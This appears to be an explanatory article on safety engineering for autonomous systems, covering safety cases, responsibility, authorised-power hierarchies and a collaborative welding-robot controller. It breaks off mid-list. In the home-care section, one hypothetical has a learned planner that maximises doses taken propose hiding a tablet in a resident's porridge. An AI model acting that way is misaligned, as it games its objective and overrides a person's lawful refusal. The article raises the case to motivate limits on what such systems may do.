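# Reducing risk from autonomous systems in safety-critical use: engineering practice

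## Risk, safeguards and responsibility in safety engineering

An autonomous system is a machine that makes decisions without direct human control, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone or a mobile warehouse robot. Many of these machines are safety-critical, which means that a failure can injure or kill someone. Safety engineers work out how a system could cause harm, change its design and operation to make harm less likely or less severe, and set out the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Most of their methods predate autonomous systems. Engineers developed them for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and chemical works, where a trained person was usually present to notice trouble and act.

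To illustrate the terms, suppose a company uses knee-high robots to deliver groceries along city pavements. Each robot travels at walking pace and steers by cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Nobody walks beside the robots, and one supervisor in a control room watches twenty of them on screens.

### Hazard, risk and tolerable risk

A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. A robot rolling towards a toddler who has just stepped out of a shop is a hazard, and the harm that may follow is the toddler's broken leg. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so the company has to weigh both a bruised shin every week and a fractured hip every ten years. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, adds exposure as a factor. A thousand robots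 running for years have far more chances to cause the same injury than two robots on a week's trial.

A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Engineers who draw bow-tie diagrams, which chart the paths from causes to consequences, call it a barrier. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place. It never reaches zero for a machine that moves among people, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable.

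A risk below that threshold may still need to be reduced. In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) call a system acceptably safe only if its risks are tolerable and its makers and operators have also reduced them as far as practicable, a principle they trace to British health and safety law, among other sources. If a further measure is practical and proportionate, the company must adopt it or justify leaving it out. For example, if a foam bumper costing a few pounds would halve the number of bruised shins, the company should fit it even if its injury rate already satisfies the regulator. But it need not take a disproportionate measure such as sending an attendant out with every robot, just as an airline need not ground its aircraft.

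People disagree about where the threshold should lie for an autonomous machine. For driverless vehicles, lawmakers have mostly compared the machine with a person. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defined unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the rules a UN vehicle-standards forum approved in June 2026 require driving at least as good as a competent human's.

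In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), safety researchers at the University of York, doubt that directly comparing an autonomous system with its conventional equivalent is enough, because people may tolerate a different level of risk from each. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, criticises car makers for defining safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In *Quick Look at Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) says this amounts to "not dangerous enough to be recalled". Koopman (2024) had already suggested defining safety as meeting a set of constraints.

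### The order of risk reduction

Engineers rank safeguards in much the same order across industries. The best option is to remove the hazard by design. A light robot with rounded edges and a motor too weak to exceed walking pace cannot hit anyone very hard, whatever its software does. Engineered safeguards come next. They leave the hazard in place and act against it, for example with a bumper switch that cuts power to the wheels on contact, or a separate distance sensor that applies the brakes. Warnings, training and procedures come last. A company can fit its robots with flags and beepers, and teach its supervisors when to halt the fleet.

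Measures that depend on fewer things going right during use come first. A light robot stays light without anyone having to act. A bumper switch has to work every time, so someone has to test it. A warning helps only if a person notices it, understands it and has time to respond, and pedestrians have not been trained to do this.

However, removing a hazard by design can make a system less useful and therefore harder to sell. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, point out that developers can make a driverless vehicle's surroundings more manageable by confining it to a small, closely mapped area, but that the vehicle then does less of what people wanted it for.

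### Layers of protection and common-cause failure

No safeguard works every time, so engineers use several against the same harm, called layers of protection. In an invented example, a robot's cameras miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters and its bumper switch fails once in 100 contacts. If the two fail independently, the chance of both failing in one encounter is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000.

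That multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose both devices run through one circuit board, and the board freezes once in 10,000 encounters while the wheels keep turning. The chance of losing both layers becomes roughly 1/10,000 + 1/100,000, eleven times the earlier figure, and better cameras would hardly improve it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables several layers together.

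Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Other Autonomous Vehicle Safety Argument Observations*, give the example of vehicles in which a human supervisor can switch off the automation with a big red button. If engineers wire the button into the main driving computer, a fault in that computer can disable the button just when the supervisor needs it, so the button needs an independent circuit.

Failures can share a non-electrical cause. Low sun can dazzle every camera on a robot at once, and the same software bug is present in every robot in the fleet. Shared causes also weaken safety claims that rest only on long test mileage, because the statistics behind those claims assume that failures are random and independent. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that some failures are neither.

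### When no operator can step in

The designers of an ordinary car count on the driver as the last layer of protection. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, which is how well a competent driver could cope with the malfunction. A good controllability rating generally lowers the integrity requirements on the component. Without a driver, the same component no longer qualifies for that reduction.

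Drivers compensate for more vehicle faults than is obvious. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives examples that include pressing hard on the brake pedal when power assistance fails, controlling the car after a tyre blowout, and stopping by starlight after the headlights go out at speed. A firm that fits a self-driving kit to another maker's car may never see the original safety analysis, and then has to guess which of these abilities the kit must reproduce. The paper advises such a firm to analyse the vehicle's possible malfunctions afresh, and also to treat defects already seen on comparable cars as credible, including a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the actual direction of travel. The grocery company would face the same problem if it built its robot on a powered-wheelchair chassis whose designers had assumed a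 rider with a hand on the joystick.

Having no operator also changes who makes the operating decisions. Design decisions then affect what happens in service more directly, as Ryan Conmy and colleagues observe. In an example from Burton and colleagues, an image classifier may give an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks identical to a human, it may give the same object a 26% probability of being a person and 67% of being a road sign. A driver would look and decide, but the pavement robot's engineer has to decide months earlier, by choosing the probability at which the robot brakes and how long it keeps braking after the probability falls.

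John McDermid argues in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill to do so, and that the knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system itself. A robot at walking pace covers two metres in about a second and a half, which is too little time for a supervisor watching twenty screens to see a toddler in its path, let alone act. In such cases, McDermid argues, people exercise control by deciding whether to deploy the system. Before deploying it, they need good reason to be confident that it can switch itself off safely or, where switching off would be dangerous, keep working until it reaches a state of minimum risk.

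### The operational design domain and the minimal risk condition

An operational design domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which engineers have designed a system to work. A delivery robot's domain might be mapped pavements at least a metre and a half wide, in daylight, without snow or ice. This limit makes the engineers' task manageable, because they don't have to show that the robot can cope with a blizzard. But snow can start during a delivery, and Koopman asks who or what handles the departure from the domain when there is no operator.

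An autonomous system that cannot continue its task is usually required to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a safe stop. The best state depends on where the machine is and what has gone wrong. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition by the British standards body BSI, gives the examples of a car on a fast road, which might pull onto the hard shoulder after a minor sensor fault, and a slow urban shuttle, which might halt at once if its forward lidar is damaged. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of such conditions to suit different kinds of degradation. McDermid notes that a car may need only tens of seconds to reach its minimal risk condition, but a ship may have to keep operating with a fault for several days to reach port.

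A stationary machine can be dangerous too. If the robot stops across a dropped kerb, a wheelchair user may have to go into the road to get round it. Rule-makers have left much of this open. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance on the UN driving rules, the possible end states range from stopping in lane to driving on to the nearest parking spot, and the rules do not fix how the vehicle gets there. The vehicle engineers' association SAE, in *ADS* (2026), pointed out that a manufacturer need not report a vehicle that reaches its end state in an unsafe place, and that the rules do not define an unsafe place. This is a serious omission, because engineers would learn from reports of bad stops that a fallback had become a hazard.

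### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The team writing it has to look for evidence against the system as well as for it, and Dstl believes a team that finds no evidence against its system probably has not looked hard enough.

For driverless vehicles, the safety case is becoming a legal requirement in many countries. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN forum built its new rules around one. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), noted that this approach was already preferred to a single pass mark for performance in an earlier draft, which took about ten years to develop. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft regulation on 30 July 2026, and it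 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

The July 2026 version of York's SACE guidance shows how engineers can build such a case for an autonomous system. Hawkins and colleagues start from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and split the argument for that claim into two branches. One covers operation inside the defined context, and the other covers operation outside it, whether a person has taken over or the system has left that context. The main inputs need their own supporting arguments. For example, a list of hazardous scenarios comes with reasons for believing that it is complete enough.

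The first stage is to describe what the system does by itself, the domain it operates in and the scenarios it will meet there. The description needs enough detail to show differences that affect safety. An entry for "doors" that omits their material will miss glass doors, which lidar may fail to detect, and an entry for "people" may hide relevant differences between children and adults. But too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

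The team then looks for hazardous scenarios. At each point where the system must select an action, the team compares the actual situation with what the software has registered and with each action open to the machine. Hawkins and colleagues analyse the case of a robot with an object on its planned path, and their analysis applies almost unchanged to the pavement robot.

| Object on the path? | Object registered by the software? | Action | Outcome |
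|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Steer round it | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | No | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | No | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

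Stopping can be hazardous even when the sensors are right. False alarms can also be hazardous. In another of the guidance's examples, a car at a roundabout stops for a cyclist who is not there, and the vehicle behind may run into it.

The team then writes a safe operating concept, which is a set of requirements on the whole system that addresses each of these scenarios. One requirement might be that the robot sounds a warning whenever it is moving and a person is present. In later stages, the team turns these into requirements for the design of each subsystem, looks for hazardous failures introduced by the design itself, covers operation outside the domain, and verifies the result. The guidance assumes that the team searches for common-cause failures throughout.

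SACE has deliberate limits. Its users must define "sufficiently safe" themselves, and it leaves legal and ethical questions to separate guidance. It applies to one system at a time and covers only the work before deployment, so the grocery company could follow every stage without making anyone responsible for finding out, two winters later, that the bumper switches are rusting.

### Who is responsible

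Responsibility has several senses, which people easily confuse when discussing an accident. Ryan Conmy and colleagues distinguish them using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Role responsibility means the tasks and duties attached to a role, such as a technician's duty to test the bumper switches. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, which a rusty switch can do as well as a person. Legal responsibility usually means liability, which can require someone to pay compensation, obey an order or accept punishment, sometimes even when they were not at fault. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. Contributing to a harm is generally necessary for blame but not enough.

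The paper illustrates the difference with a database of more than 100,000 road-sign images, many of them wrongly labelled. Engineers use it to train a car's image classifier, the classifier fails to recognise a stop sign, and an accident follows. The curators' errors contributed to the accident, but the curators never expected anyone to use the images in a safety-critical product. The engineers who chose the data seem more to blame.

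Before an accident, responsibility means having duties to prevent it, and a safety case mainly records how people have met those duties. Afterwards, responsibility means having to answer for what happened, and investigators can use the safety case to check whether each person did what they should have.

Even then, it is often unclear who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands: when many people in an organisation shape a decision, it can be difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Suppose the robot hits the toddler after a supplier changed the spring in the switch, an engineer raised the braking threshold because the robots kept stopping for litter, a manager opened a busier street to them, and a technician skipped a test that appeared on no schedule. Burton and colleagues describe two gaps that can arise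 in such cases. In the responsibility gap, several people helped to cause the harm, but none had enough control to deserve the blame. In the liability gap, the injured person bears the loss because nobody else is legally required to pay.

Thompson proposed that organisations build in responsibility from the start, and Ryan Conmy and colleagues propose to do this by writing roles and their duties into the safety case. Conventional failure analysis tends to stop at the component that failed, such as a circuit board. Ryan Conmy and colleagues want it to also cover the people whose decisions lay behind the component, while those people can still change their decisions.

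## Authorised power: limiting what each part of a system may do alone

A safety case can name the people responsible for a system, but it cannot stop the system from doing something that none of them approved. Tony Gillespie, a systems engineer at University College London, proposes building the approval into the control software. Designers give each part of the system a set of actions it may take alone. It must refer any other action to a higher level, and ultimately to a person, as a manager approves small purchases but takes large ones to a director.

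Gillespie defined authorised power in a 2019 textbook. The chapter *Risk Reduction for Autonomous Systems* (Gillespie, 2021) followed, and Gillespie (2022) applied the idea to teams in which people and machines pass tasks to one another.

### Tracing every action to a person

The whole proposal is governed by the requirement that an enquiry be able to trace responsibility for every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. Gillespie drew this from legal opinion, especially the English and Scottish Law Commissions' 2022 report on automated vehicles. The commissions considered graded levels of autonomy legally meaningless, because a vehicle either drives itself or does not. If it does, the organisations that supply and maintain the driving system are responsible. Otherwise, the driver is. The commissions also wanted vehicles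 to record data for accident enquiries.

A requirement to identify who allowed a system's action reduces risk mainly through the work it makes designers do beforehand, because naming someone after an accident does not prevent that accident. For an enquiry to find out who allowed a delivery robot to cross a road, for example, somebody must already have decided whether it could.

To make such decisions visible, Gillespie separates making a decision from having the authority to act on it. Gillespie's magazine article *How to engineer self-driving cars with risk and responsibility in mind*, reposted by Self Driving Cars 360, gives two examples from ordinary cars. A driver who switches on cruise control authorises it to act on its own decisions to speed up or slow down, until the driver takes that authority back. A satnav makes decisions about the route, but only the driver can act on them.

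Authorised power is the set of actions that a part of the system may take without referring to its superior. It may take no others on its own. This limit is stricter than a list of prohibitions. If engineers only forbid a pavement delivery robot to enter roads and railway lines, it may still roll down a boat ramp that nobody thought of. Permitting it to use only mapped pavements rules out the ramp without anyone having to foresee it.

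### The 4D/RCS hierarchy

For the limits to work, engineers must be able to identify where in the software each action gets its authority. Gillespie uses 4D/RCS, an existing blueprint that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and its partners developed for unmanned military vehicles. Albus, Huang and colleagues (*4D/RCS*, 2002) modelled it on an army's chain of command.

Its building block is a node, which can be a machine, a person or a mixture of the two. Each node has four functions, which draw on a store of knowledge:

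- Sensory processing turns sensor signals into objects and events, such as a parked van eight metres ahead.
- World modelling maintains an estimate of the surroundings and predicts what would follow from each possible action.
- Value judgement scores those predictions against the node's goals.
- The behaviour generator selects a plan and sends orders to the nodes below.

Orders pass down a tree in which each node has one superior, but information can pass between any two nodes. Investigators can therefore trace an order back up a single path, even if the information behind it came from many sources.

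Higher nodes plan further ahead and in less detail. In an example from Albus and colleagues, the node for a single actuator, such as a steering motor, plans 50 milliseconds ahead and issues a new command every 5 milliseconds. The node for the whole vehicle plans a minute ahead and replans every 5 seconds, and the node for a battalion of 160 or more vehicles plans a day ahead.

The institute designed earlier versions of this blueprint for experimental ground vehicles in Demo III, a US Army research programme. Gillespie added authorised power later, so that work is not evidence for authorised power.

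### How a node reaches a decision

Gillespie sets out a sequence that every node follows. Suppose one node plans routes for the pavement robot. It is allowed to use mapped pavements and to deliver up to ten minutes late. Roadworks are blocking the usual route to a customer.

1. The node receives a task from its superior, with criteria for success: deliver to 14 Mill Lane by three o'clock.
2. It checks the task against its authorised power. Deliveries are within its authority, so it continues.
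3. It generates plans and predicts the consequences of each. Passing the roadworks on the road would get the robot there at 2.55, a long detour on pavements at 3.20, and waiting for the workers to leave at 3.45.
4. It ranks the plans, and the road comes first.
5. It checks the top plan against its authorised power. The road is not a mapped pavement, so the node rejects that plan and tries the next. The detour and the wait would both make the delivery more than ten minutes late, so it rejects those too.
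6. Had a plan passed, the node would have acted on it and instructed the nodes below. With no permitted plan left, it carries out a fail-safe plan, parking the robot at the edge of the pavement, and informs its superior.

The node needs separate checks on the task and the method, because a permitted task can be carried out in a forbidden way. Here, the system may make the delivery, but not by travelling along the road.

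The superior then looks for a solution within its own wider authority. If dispatch software can move the deadline, for example, the robot takes the detour. If no automated node can solve the problem, the problem goes to the human supervisor. In the version for cars on Self Driving Cars 360, a node without authority can seek new information first, and the referral does not have to go to the driver.

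A superior may also change a subordinate's limits temporarily if its own predictions support the change. This makes the system more flexible but weakens the guarantee, because the limits then depend on the superior's decisions. If dispatch software can add roads to the route planner's permissions, whoever gave the dispatch software that power has in effect permitted the planner to use roads.

### Where machine learning may sit

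Machine learning helps a robot cope with untidy surroundings but makes its behaviour harder to predict. Gillespie confines each learning algorithm to one node and treats its output as one option among several. The value judgement function ranks the options, and the behaviour generator checks the top-ranked one against the same limits. Suppose a learned route planner finds that cutting across a petrol station forecourt saves four minutes. The node will reject the short cut however often the planner proposes it, because a forecourt is not a mapped pavement.

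Learning can therefore be used in the sensing, world-modelling and value-judgement functions. Gillespie would keep it out of the behaviour generator, or at most allow comparison tools that engineers have developed with AI and tested to make sure they do not change after installation. This arrangement resembles runtime assurance, which checks a controller's proposed actions for safety during operation, but it also checks whether those actions are authorised.

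However, the check cannot correct errors in the robot's model of the world. If a learned image classifier labels a cycle lane as pavement, the check will approve a plan to drive along it. Gillespie acknowledges that uncertain sensor interpretation and incomplete world models remain an underlying problem, but replies that the architecture shows where the uncertainty enters and limits its effects. This is a good answer for a learned planner, which cannot go beyond its list, but a weaker one for a learned classifier, because the robot relies on the classifier to tell whether an action is on the list.

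A programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, provides some practical evidence that learning can work inside this hierarchy. Engineers first put learning only in the world models of ground robots and later added it to other functions. Gillespie points out that this was a single system and that it used learning mainly for sensing. The work also predates authorised power, so it could not test whether the limits prevent harm. The 2022 paper applies the limits to scenarios but reports no trial with a working machine.

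### The home-care robot, level by level

The most detailed of these scenarios involves a robot that cares for an elderly person in a single-storey home. A health-care provider leases out the robot and is responsible for maintaining and updating it. The resident leads the team and gives the robot its instructions. Gillespie only sketches the robot's five levels, so some of the household details below are illustrative. The limits at Levels 2 to 4 are Gillespie's defaults for human-machine teams in general.

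| Level | Job in the home | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Resident | Gives instructions, accepts or refuses care | The robot may not override a refusal by force |
| 2. Interface | Talks with the resident, monitors health and mood, raises problems | Limited use of outside resources; options must stay within fixed criteria |
| 3. Task manager | Divides resources among tasks, contacts medical and emergency services | May move resources between tasks, but may instruct only a restricted set |
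| 4. Task nodes | Each runs one task, such as medication or meals | May use only resources already assigned; must follow safety protocols |
| 5. Resources | Pill dispenser, wheels, sensors | Preset limits on physical and software outputs |

When a resident's tablet is due, the task manager gives the job to the medication node, the dispenser releases one dose, and the robot offers it. The robot may do all of this alone, provided a clinician has approved the medicine. The resident may legally refuse the tablet, and forcing it on them would be assault, so no node has the power to do so. A learned planner that maximises the number of doses taken might propose crushing the tablet into the resident's porridge, but no node is authorised to do that either.

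In Gillespie's example, the interface then gives an instruction to offer the tablet again in five minutes. After several refusals it raises an alert, because the situation now needs a medical judgement from outside the home. This is the task's fail-safe mode. The referral bypasses the resident, who is supposed to be at the top of the hierarchy, and goes to a clinician outside the hierarchy.

Who is responsible for a missed dose depends on why the resident missed it. A resident may lawfully refuse a dose. If the dispenser jams because nobody serviced it, the provider is responsible. If the robot waits for six refusals before referring the matter upwards, when missing the tablet becomes dangerous after two, the enquiry should focus on the person who chose six. Gillespie accepts that authorised power places responsibility for safety on whoever specifies what a node must refer upwards.

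Calling the emergency services is harder. Suppose the resident falls at three in the morning. The robot monitors movement and heartbeat, and can compare them with what it expects of that person at that hour. It may ask, without being prompted, whether the resident is hurt. If the resident can answer, the robot lets them decide whether to call for help. If there is no answer, the robot can act only on authority given in advance, perhaps an instruction to call an ambulance after thirty seconds of silence. The task manager then chooses which service to contact, based on how far and in what way the resident's condition differs from the expected one. It must also respect limits on sharing confidential medical records. Clinicians remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment.

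If the call fails because the robot's phone contract has lapsed, the provider is responsible. If the interface mistakes a fall for sleep, the enquiry will trace the error to the organisation that designed the interface. But if the resident refuses an ambulance while confused by a head injury, the log will record that the resident made the decision as the team's leader, even though they may have been unfit to make it.

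Gillespie says that an interface that makes emergency calls must meet at least a safety-related software standard, and may have to meet the higher safety-critical one. Either would be demanding for software whose model of the resident keeps evolving. Gillespie also calls the link to medical professionals a large research challenge, so the example describes what engineers would have to achieve for emergency calls, but not yet how they could do it.

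### Harms that depend on context

An action can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. Gillespie suggests that the home-care robot might offer more hot drinks during a cold snap. A permission to "offer hot drinks" covers giving tea to a resident sitting at a table, which is safe, and to one dozing in an armchair, who could be scalded.

Gillespie replies that the check covers an action's predicted consequences as well as the action itself. In effect, the node tests whether the consequences are reasonable. At the lower levels, engineers can often define "reasonable" as a number, such as a maximum force or temperature, but at the higher levels it is a legal and social idea. Learned software might assess it better than fixed rules, but software is a poor safeguard if nobody can predict its behaviour. Gillespie therefore wants lawyers, social scientists and engineers to work out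 fixed limits together, over several rounds.

Engineers probably could not completely specify what an autonomous system should do. Burton and colleagues call this difficulty a semantic gap, meaning that the normal conditions for a complete specification are absent. Driving has many such cases. Self Driving Cars 360 gives the example of a driverless car behind another car that is overtaking a parked vehicle, with oncoming traffic approaching. The driverless car could stop and further delay its passengers, who are already late, or it could follow and might have to break the speed limit. A short list of permitted actions would not determine which choice is right.

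Designers can sometimes reduce how much a system needs to understand about its context. A robot that serves lukewarm tea in a lidded cup, for example, does not need to recognise whether someone is dozing. Designers can also start with easier settings. Gillespie recommends bounded systems such as airports and distribution networks, where engineers can measure progress and define exactly which node authorises each action. Private homes are much less promising because so much of what happens there is hard to quantify.

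### Whether the leader can answer in time

A human leader cannot respond in time to the fastest decisions. In the vehicle example from Albus and colleagues, the nodes that steer around obstacles replan every half second, and the nodes below them replan faster still. When a hazard develops this quickly, the fail-safe plan has to prevent the injury, and the human leader learns of the hazard afterwards.

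Even slower decisions can overload a supervisor if they arrive too often. If each of twenty pavement robots refers six decisions an hour to the same supervisor, one arrives every thirty seconds on average. Gillespie has the interface monitor the supervisor's workload through response times and other signs. When the workload is too high, the interface suggests ways to reduce it, and the supervisor chooses among them. No supervisor could query every decision, so designers also specify which types of critical action must trigger an enquiry before the system carries them out.

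These measures depend on judging well which decisions to refer to the leader. Gillespie wants few false alarms, because frequent ones would destroy the leader's trust. A leader who distrusts a node may narrow its authority, which means more decisions are referred and the leader's workload grows. Designers also have to know how long a person needs to consider each decision, which Gillespie expects to be difficult to measure in a changing system. If they underestimate it, the leader will approve actions without assessing them, which adds no protection and leaves the leader to take the blame.

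People can give some approvals in advance, as the resident did for the ambulance. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) examines whether people can use a prior contract to authorise the future actions of autonomous weapons when operations run too fast or too slowly for them to decide at the time. Approving actions in advance solves the problem of speed but makes the problem of context worse, because the approver has to imagine the circumstances in which the machine will act.

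Another way to handle a missing leader is the surrogate chain of command in 4D/RCS. Albus and colleagues have each vehicle carry a copy of its superiors' nodes, which estimates what the superiors would order if they were in contact. Gillespie suggests using temporary surrogates when a leader is overloaded. A surrogate keeps the machine working, but no human then considers the decision. The traceability requirement is met only if someone has agreed beforehand to answer for the surrogate's orders.

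### Safe parts and a safe whole

Gillespie argues that the limits on all the nodes together restrict the behaviour of the whole system. This is true in that the system can only take actions that at least one node is allowed to take, but a combination of allowed actions can still be dangerous.

Suppose the medication node gives the resident a prescribed sedative at 9 pm, and the housekeeping node moves the walking frame into the hall to clean the bedroom floor. Both nodes act within their authority, but at midnight the resident wakes, drowsy, reaches for the frame and falls. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of nodes. With five nodes and ten permitted actions each, designers can examine all fifty actions individually, but there are 100,000 combinations if every node takes one action at a time.

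Part of Gillespie's answer is that when one node revises its plan, others at the same level check it for conflicts with their own and pass any they cannot resolve to their superior. The task manager has an overview of every task, and escalation to higher levels is meant to stop small errors from building up. These measures suit disputes over resources, such as two tasks that need the robot's arm at once. The sedative and the walking frame do not compete for a resource, so the nodes would report a conflict only if a designer had already connected drowsiness with the need for the frame, a connection that has to come from a hazard analysis of the whole home.

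The shared knowledge store also creates a risk of common-cause failure, because all nodes at one level use the same world model to coordinate. If the store wrongly lists the resident as out for the day, the housekeeping node may wash the floors, the heating node may turn the temperature down and the meals node may skip lunch, and every authority check will pass. Gillespie requires strict control over changes to world models, with authorisation from the next level up, and wants models at different levels to be consistent. Consistency checks will catch the error only if another level has independent information, such as a motion sensor reading.

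### Reallocating tasks within a hierarchy

Gillespie argues that a strict chain of command can work for teams that keep redistributing their work, because nodes can transfer tasks as long as the next level up authorises the transfer. If the meals node runs short of time, the task manager can give its shopping order to another node, and investigators can see who moved it.

Nodes might respond faster if they traded tasks directly. Gillespie considers allowing this because it would reduce the task manager's work, but warns that the manager's world model might then be out of date. An order meant for the meals node could go to a node that no longer has the shopping list. Designers must decide in advance whether to permit such trades. Some jobs can't be traded in any case, including the interface's job of keeping the leader informed.

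In a small team, the leader may also have to do some of the lower-level work, which Gillespie admits does not fit the ideal hierarchy and would need detailed attention. A similar problem arises when a nurse visits the home-care robot's resident, because the robot could then receive instructions from two people. Gillespie's planetary rover scenario suggests a solution. The rover takes instructions from Earth until astronauts arrive, and protocols then prevent anyone on Earth from commanding it while it has a local leader.

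In the original architecture, Albus and colleagues also allowed the hierarchy to change during operation, so that a group of unmanned aircraft could pass from a base controller at take-off to a route controller and then to a combat controller. Each aircraft still has only one controller at a time, but crash investigators would need a log of every handover, because the controller in charge of an aircraft when it crashed may not be the one that sent it there.

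## A robot working beside people

Gillespie recommended starting with bounded settings, where engineers can define exactly what each part of a system may do. One such setting is a factory cell at a British company, where a worker and a robot arm share a welding job. Mario Gleirscher, a computer scientist then at the University of York, worked on this cell with colleagues. His method starts with a list of the cell's hazards and ends with a safety controller, a component meant to detect a hazard and act to reduce the risk.

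### The welding cell and its hazards

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) describes a task shared by a worker and a robot arm. The worker puts a part on a bench, and the arm carries it to a spot welder, holds it during the weld and brings it back. The worker then swaps it for a new one. Two sensors already protected the worker, and either could trigger an emergency stop. A range finder swept a laser beam around the welding area, and a light barrier detected anyone reaching across the bench.

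Stopping everything is safe but slow. Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration*, argue that frequent, overcautious shutdowns limit what people and robots can do together. They wanted a controller that matches its response to the hazard. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work close to people, gave them four safety modes to choose from:

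- In a monitored stop, the arm keeps its power but does not move while a person is in the shared space.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the arm slows down as a person gets closer.
- In power and force limiting, the arm may touch a person, but only with a force below a set limit.
- In hand-guided operation, the arm moves only when a person pushes it.

The 2020 analysis covers four hazards and pairs each with a response and a condition for going back to work.

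| Hazard | Response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Worker and arm use the bench at the same time | Monitored stop | Worker has left the bench |
| Worker reaches onto the bench while the arm is elsewhere | Power and force limiting if the arm brings a part over | Worker has left the bench |
| Worker enters the safeguarded area while the arm or welder is active | Welder off, arm in speed and separation monitoring | Worker has left and acknowledged a warning |
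| Worker is close to the welding spot while the arm and welder are active | Welder off, arm in monitored stop | Worker has left and someone has reset the cell |

The analysis also lists three accidents these hazards can lead to: a hard collision with the arm, lighter contact with it, and burns from welding sparks.

### Risk factors and risk structures

Gleirscher represents each hazard with a risk factor, a small model of the phases the hazard can go through. The factor is inactive while the hazard is absent, active once it is present, and mitigated when the controller has dealt with the immediate danger but the cell has not yet returned to normal work. Another phase, mishap, represents the harm itself.

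For example, the factor for the welding spot becomes active when the worker steps up to the running welder. The controller then stops the arm and the welder and displays a message telling the worker to leave. The factor is mitigated once the worker has stepped back, but it becomes inactive only after the worker has left the whole safeguarded area and the machines have restarted. Because "mitigated" and "inactive" are separate phases, engineers have to set a separate condition for restarting, which is dangerous if somebody is still inside.

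Several hazards can be present together, so Gleirscher combines the factors into a risk structure, a map of the possible combinations of phases and the actions that lead from one to another. Seven factors with three phases each would give 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations. Engineers reduce this number by stating how the factors depend on each other. For example, the arm cannot touch the worker unless one of the hazards that bring them together has already occurred. With such rules, Gleirscher and Calinescu's full model of the cell had only 122 combinations.

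The map also needs a definition of lower risk. *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2017) ranks the phases of each hazard, from worst to best, as mishap, active, mitigated and inactive. One combination of phases is better than another if at least one hazard is in a better phase and none is in a worse one. A mitigation is any action that moves the system to a better combination.

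This definition is strict. Suppose the arm backs away from a worker at the bench and swings towards a technician by the welder. The move reduces one hazard but activates another, so it does not count as a mitigation. Engineers cannot tell from the ranking which situation is safer. They have to estimate how likely and how severe each injury would be.

### Kinds of mitigation

Gleirscher (2017), in *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, sorted mitigations into classes. The paper is about cars, but the classes also fit the welding cell:

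- Fail-safe mitigations respond to faults in the machine. If the range finder stops sending readings, the controller stops the arm. A cell with a spare range finder could switch to it and carry on.
- De-escalation counters a disturbance from outside the controller before it gets worse. The arm slows down when a worker walks towards it.
- Protection prevents or reduces harm whether or not anything has failed. Padding on the arm softens a blow, as an airbag does in a car.
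- Uncontrolled mitigations are outside the machine's control. The worker sees the arm coming and steps back.

Gleirscher adds repair and maintenance, such as replacing a faulty range finder. These can remove a cause completely but may require taking the machine out of service.

Uncontrolled mitigations deserve the least credit in a safety case because nobody can guarantee them. The welding cell still depends on one because, when a worker enters the safeguarded area, the controller can switch off the welder and slow the arm, but the hazard ends only if the worker walks out. A worker who is wearing ear defenders and looking the other way may not notice a warning, so the arm must be slow enough to keep them safe for as long as they stay.

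### From a hazard list to a controller

Gleirscher (2020), in *YAP*, describes a software tool that helps engineers turn this analysis into a controller. The work has six main steps:

1. Engineers describe the cell as a set of rules. Each rule names an action by the worker, the arm or the welder, the conditions under which it can happen, and its effects.
2. They list the hazards of each activity, such as welding or exchanging parts, and enter them as risk factors with their dependencies.
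3. They score the risk of each action, and how far each change of activity or safety mode raises or lowers the risk. In the example, going from welding to exchanging parts improves the score by 2, and going from a monitored stop to speed and separation monitoring worsens it by 2.
4. They add chance events, including sensor faults and human errors.
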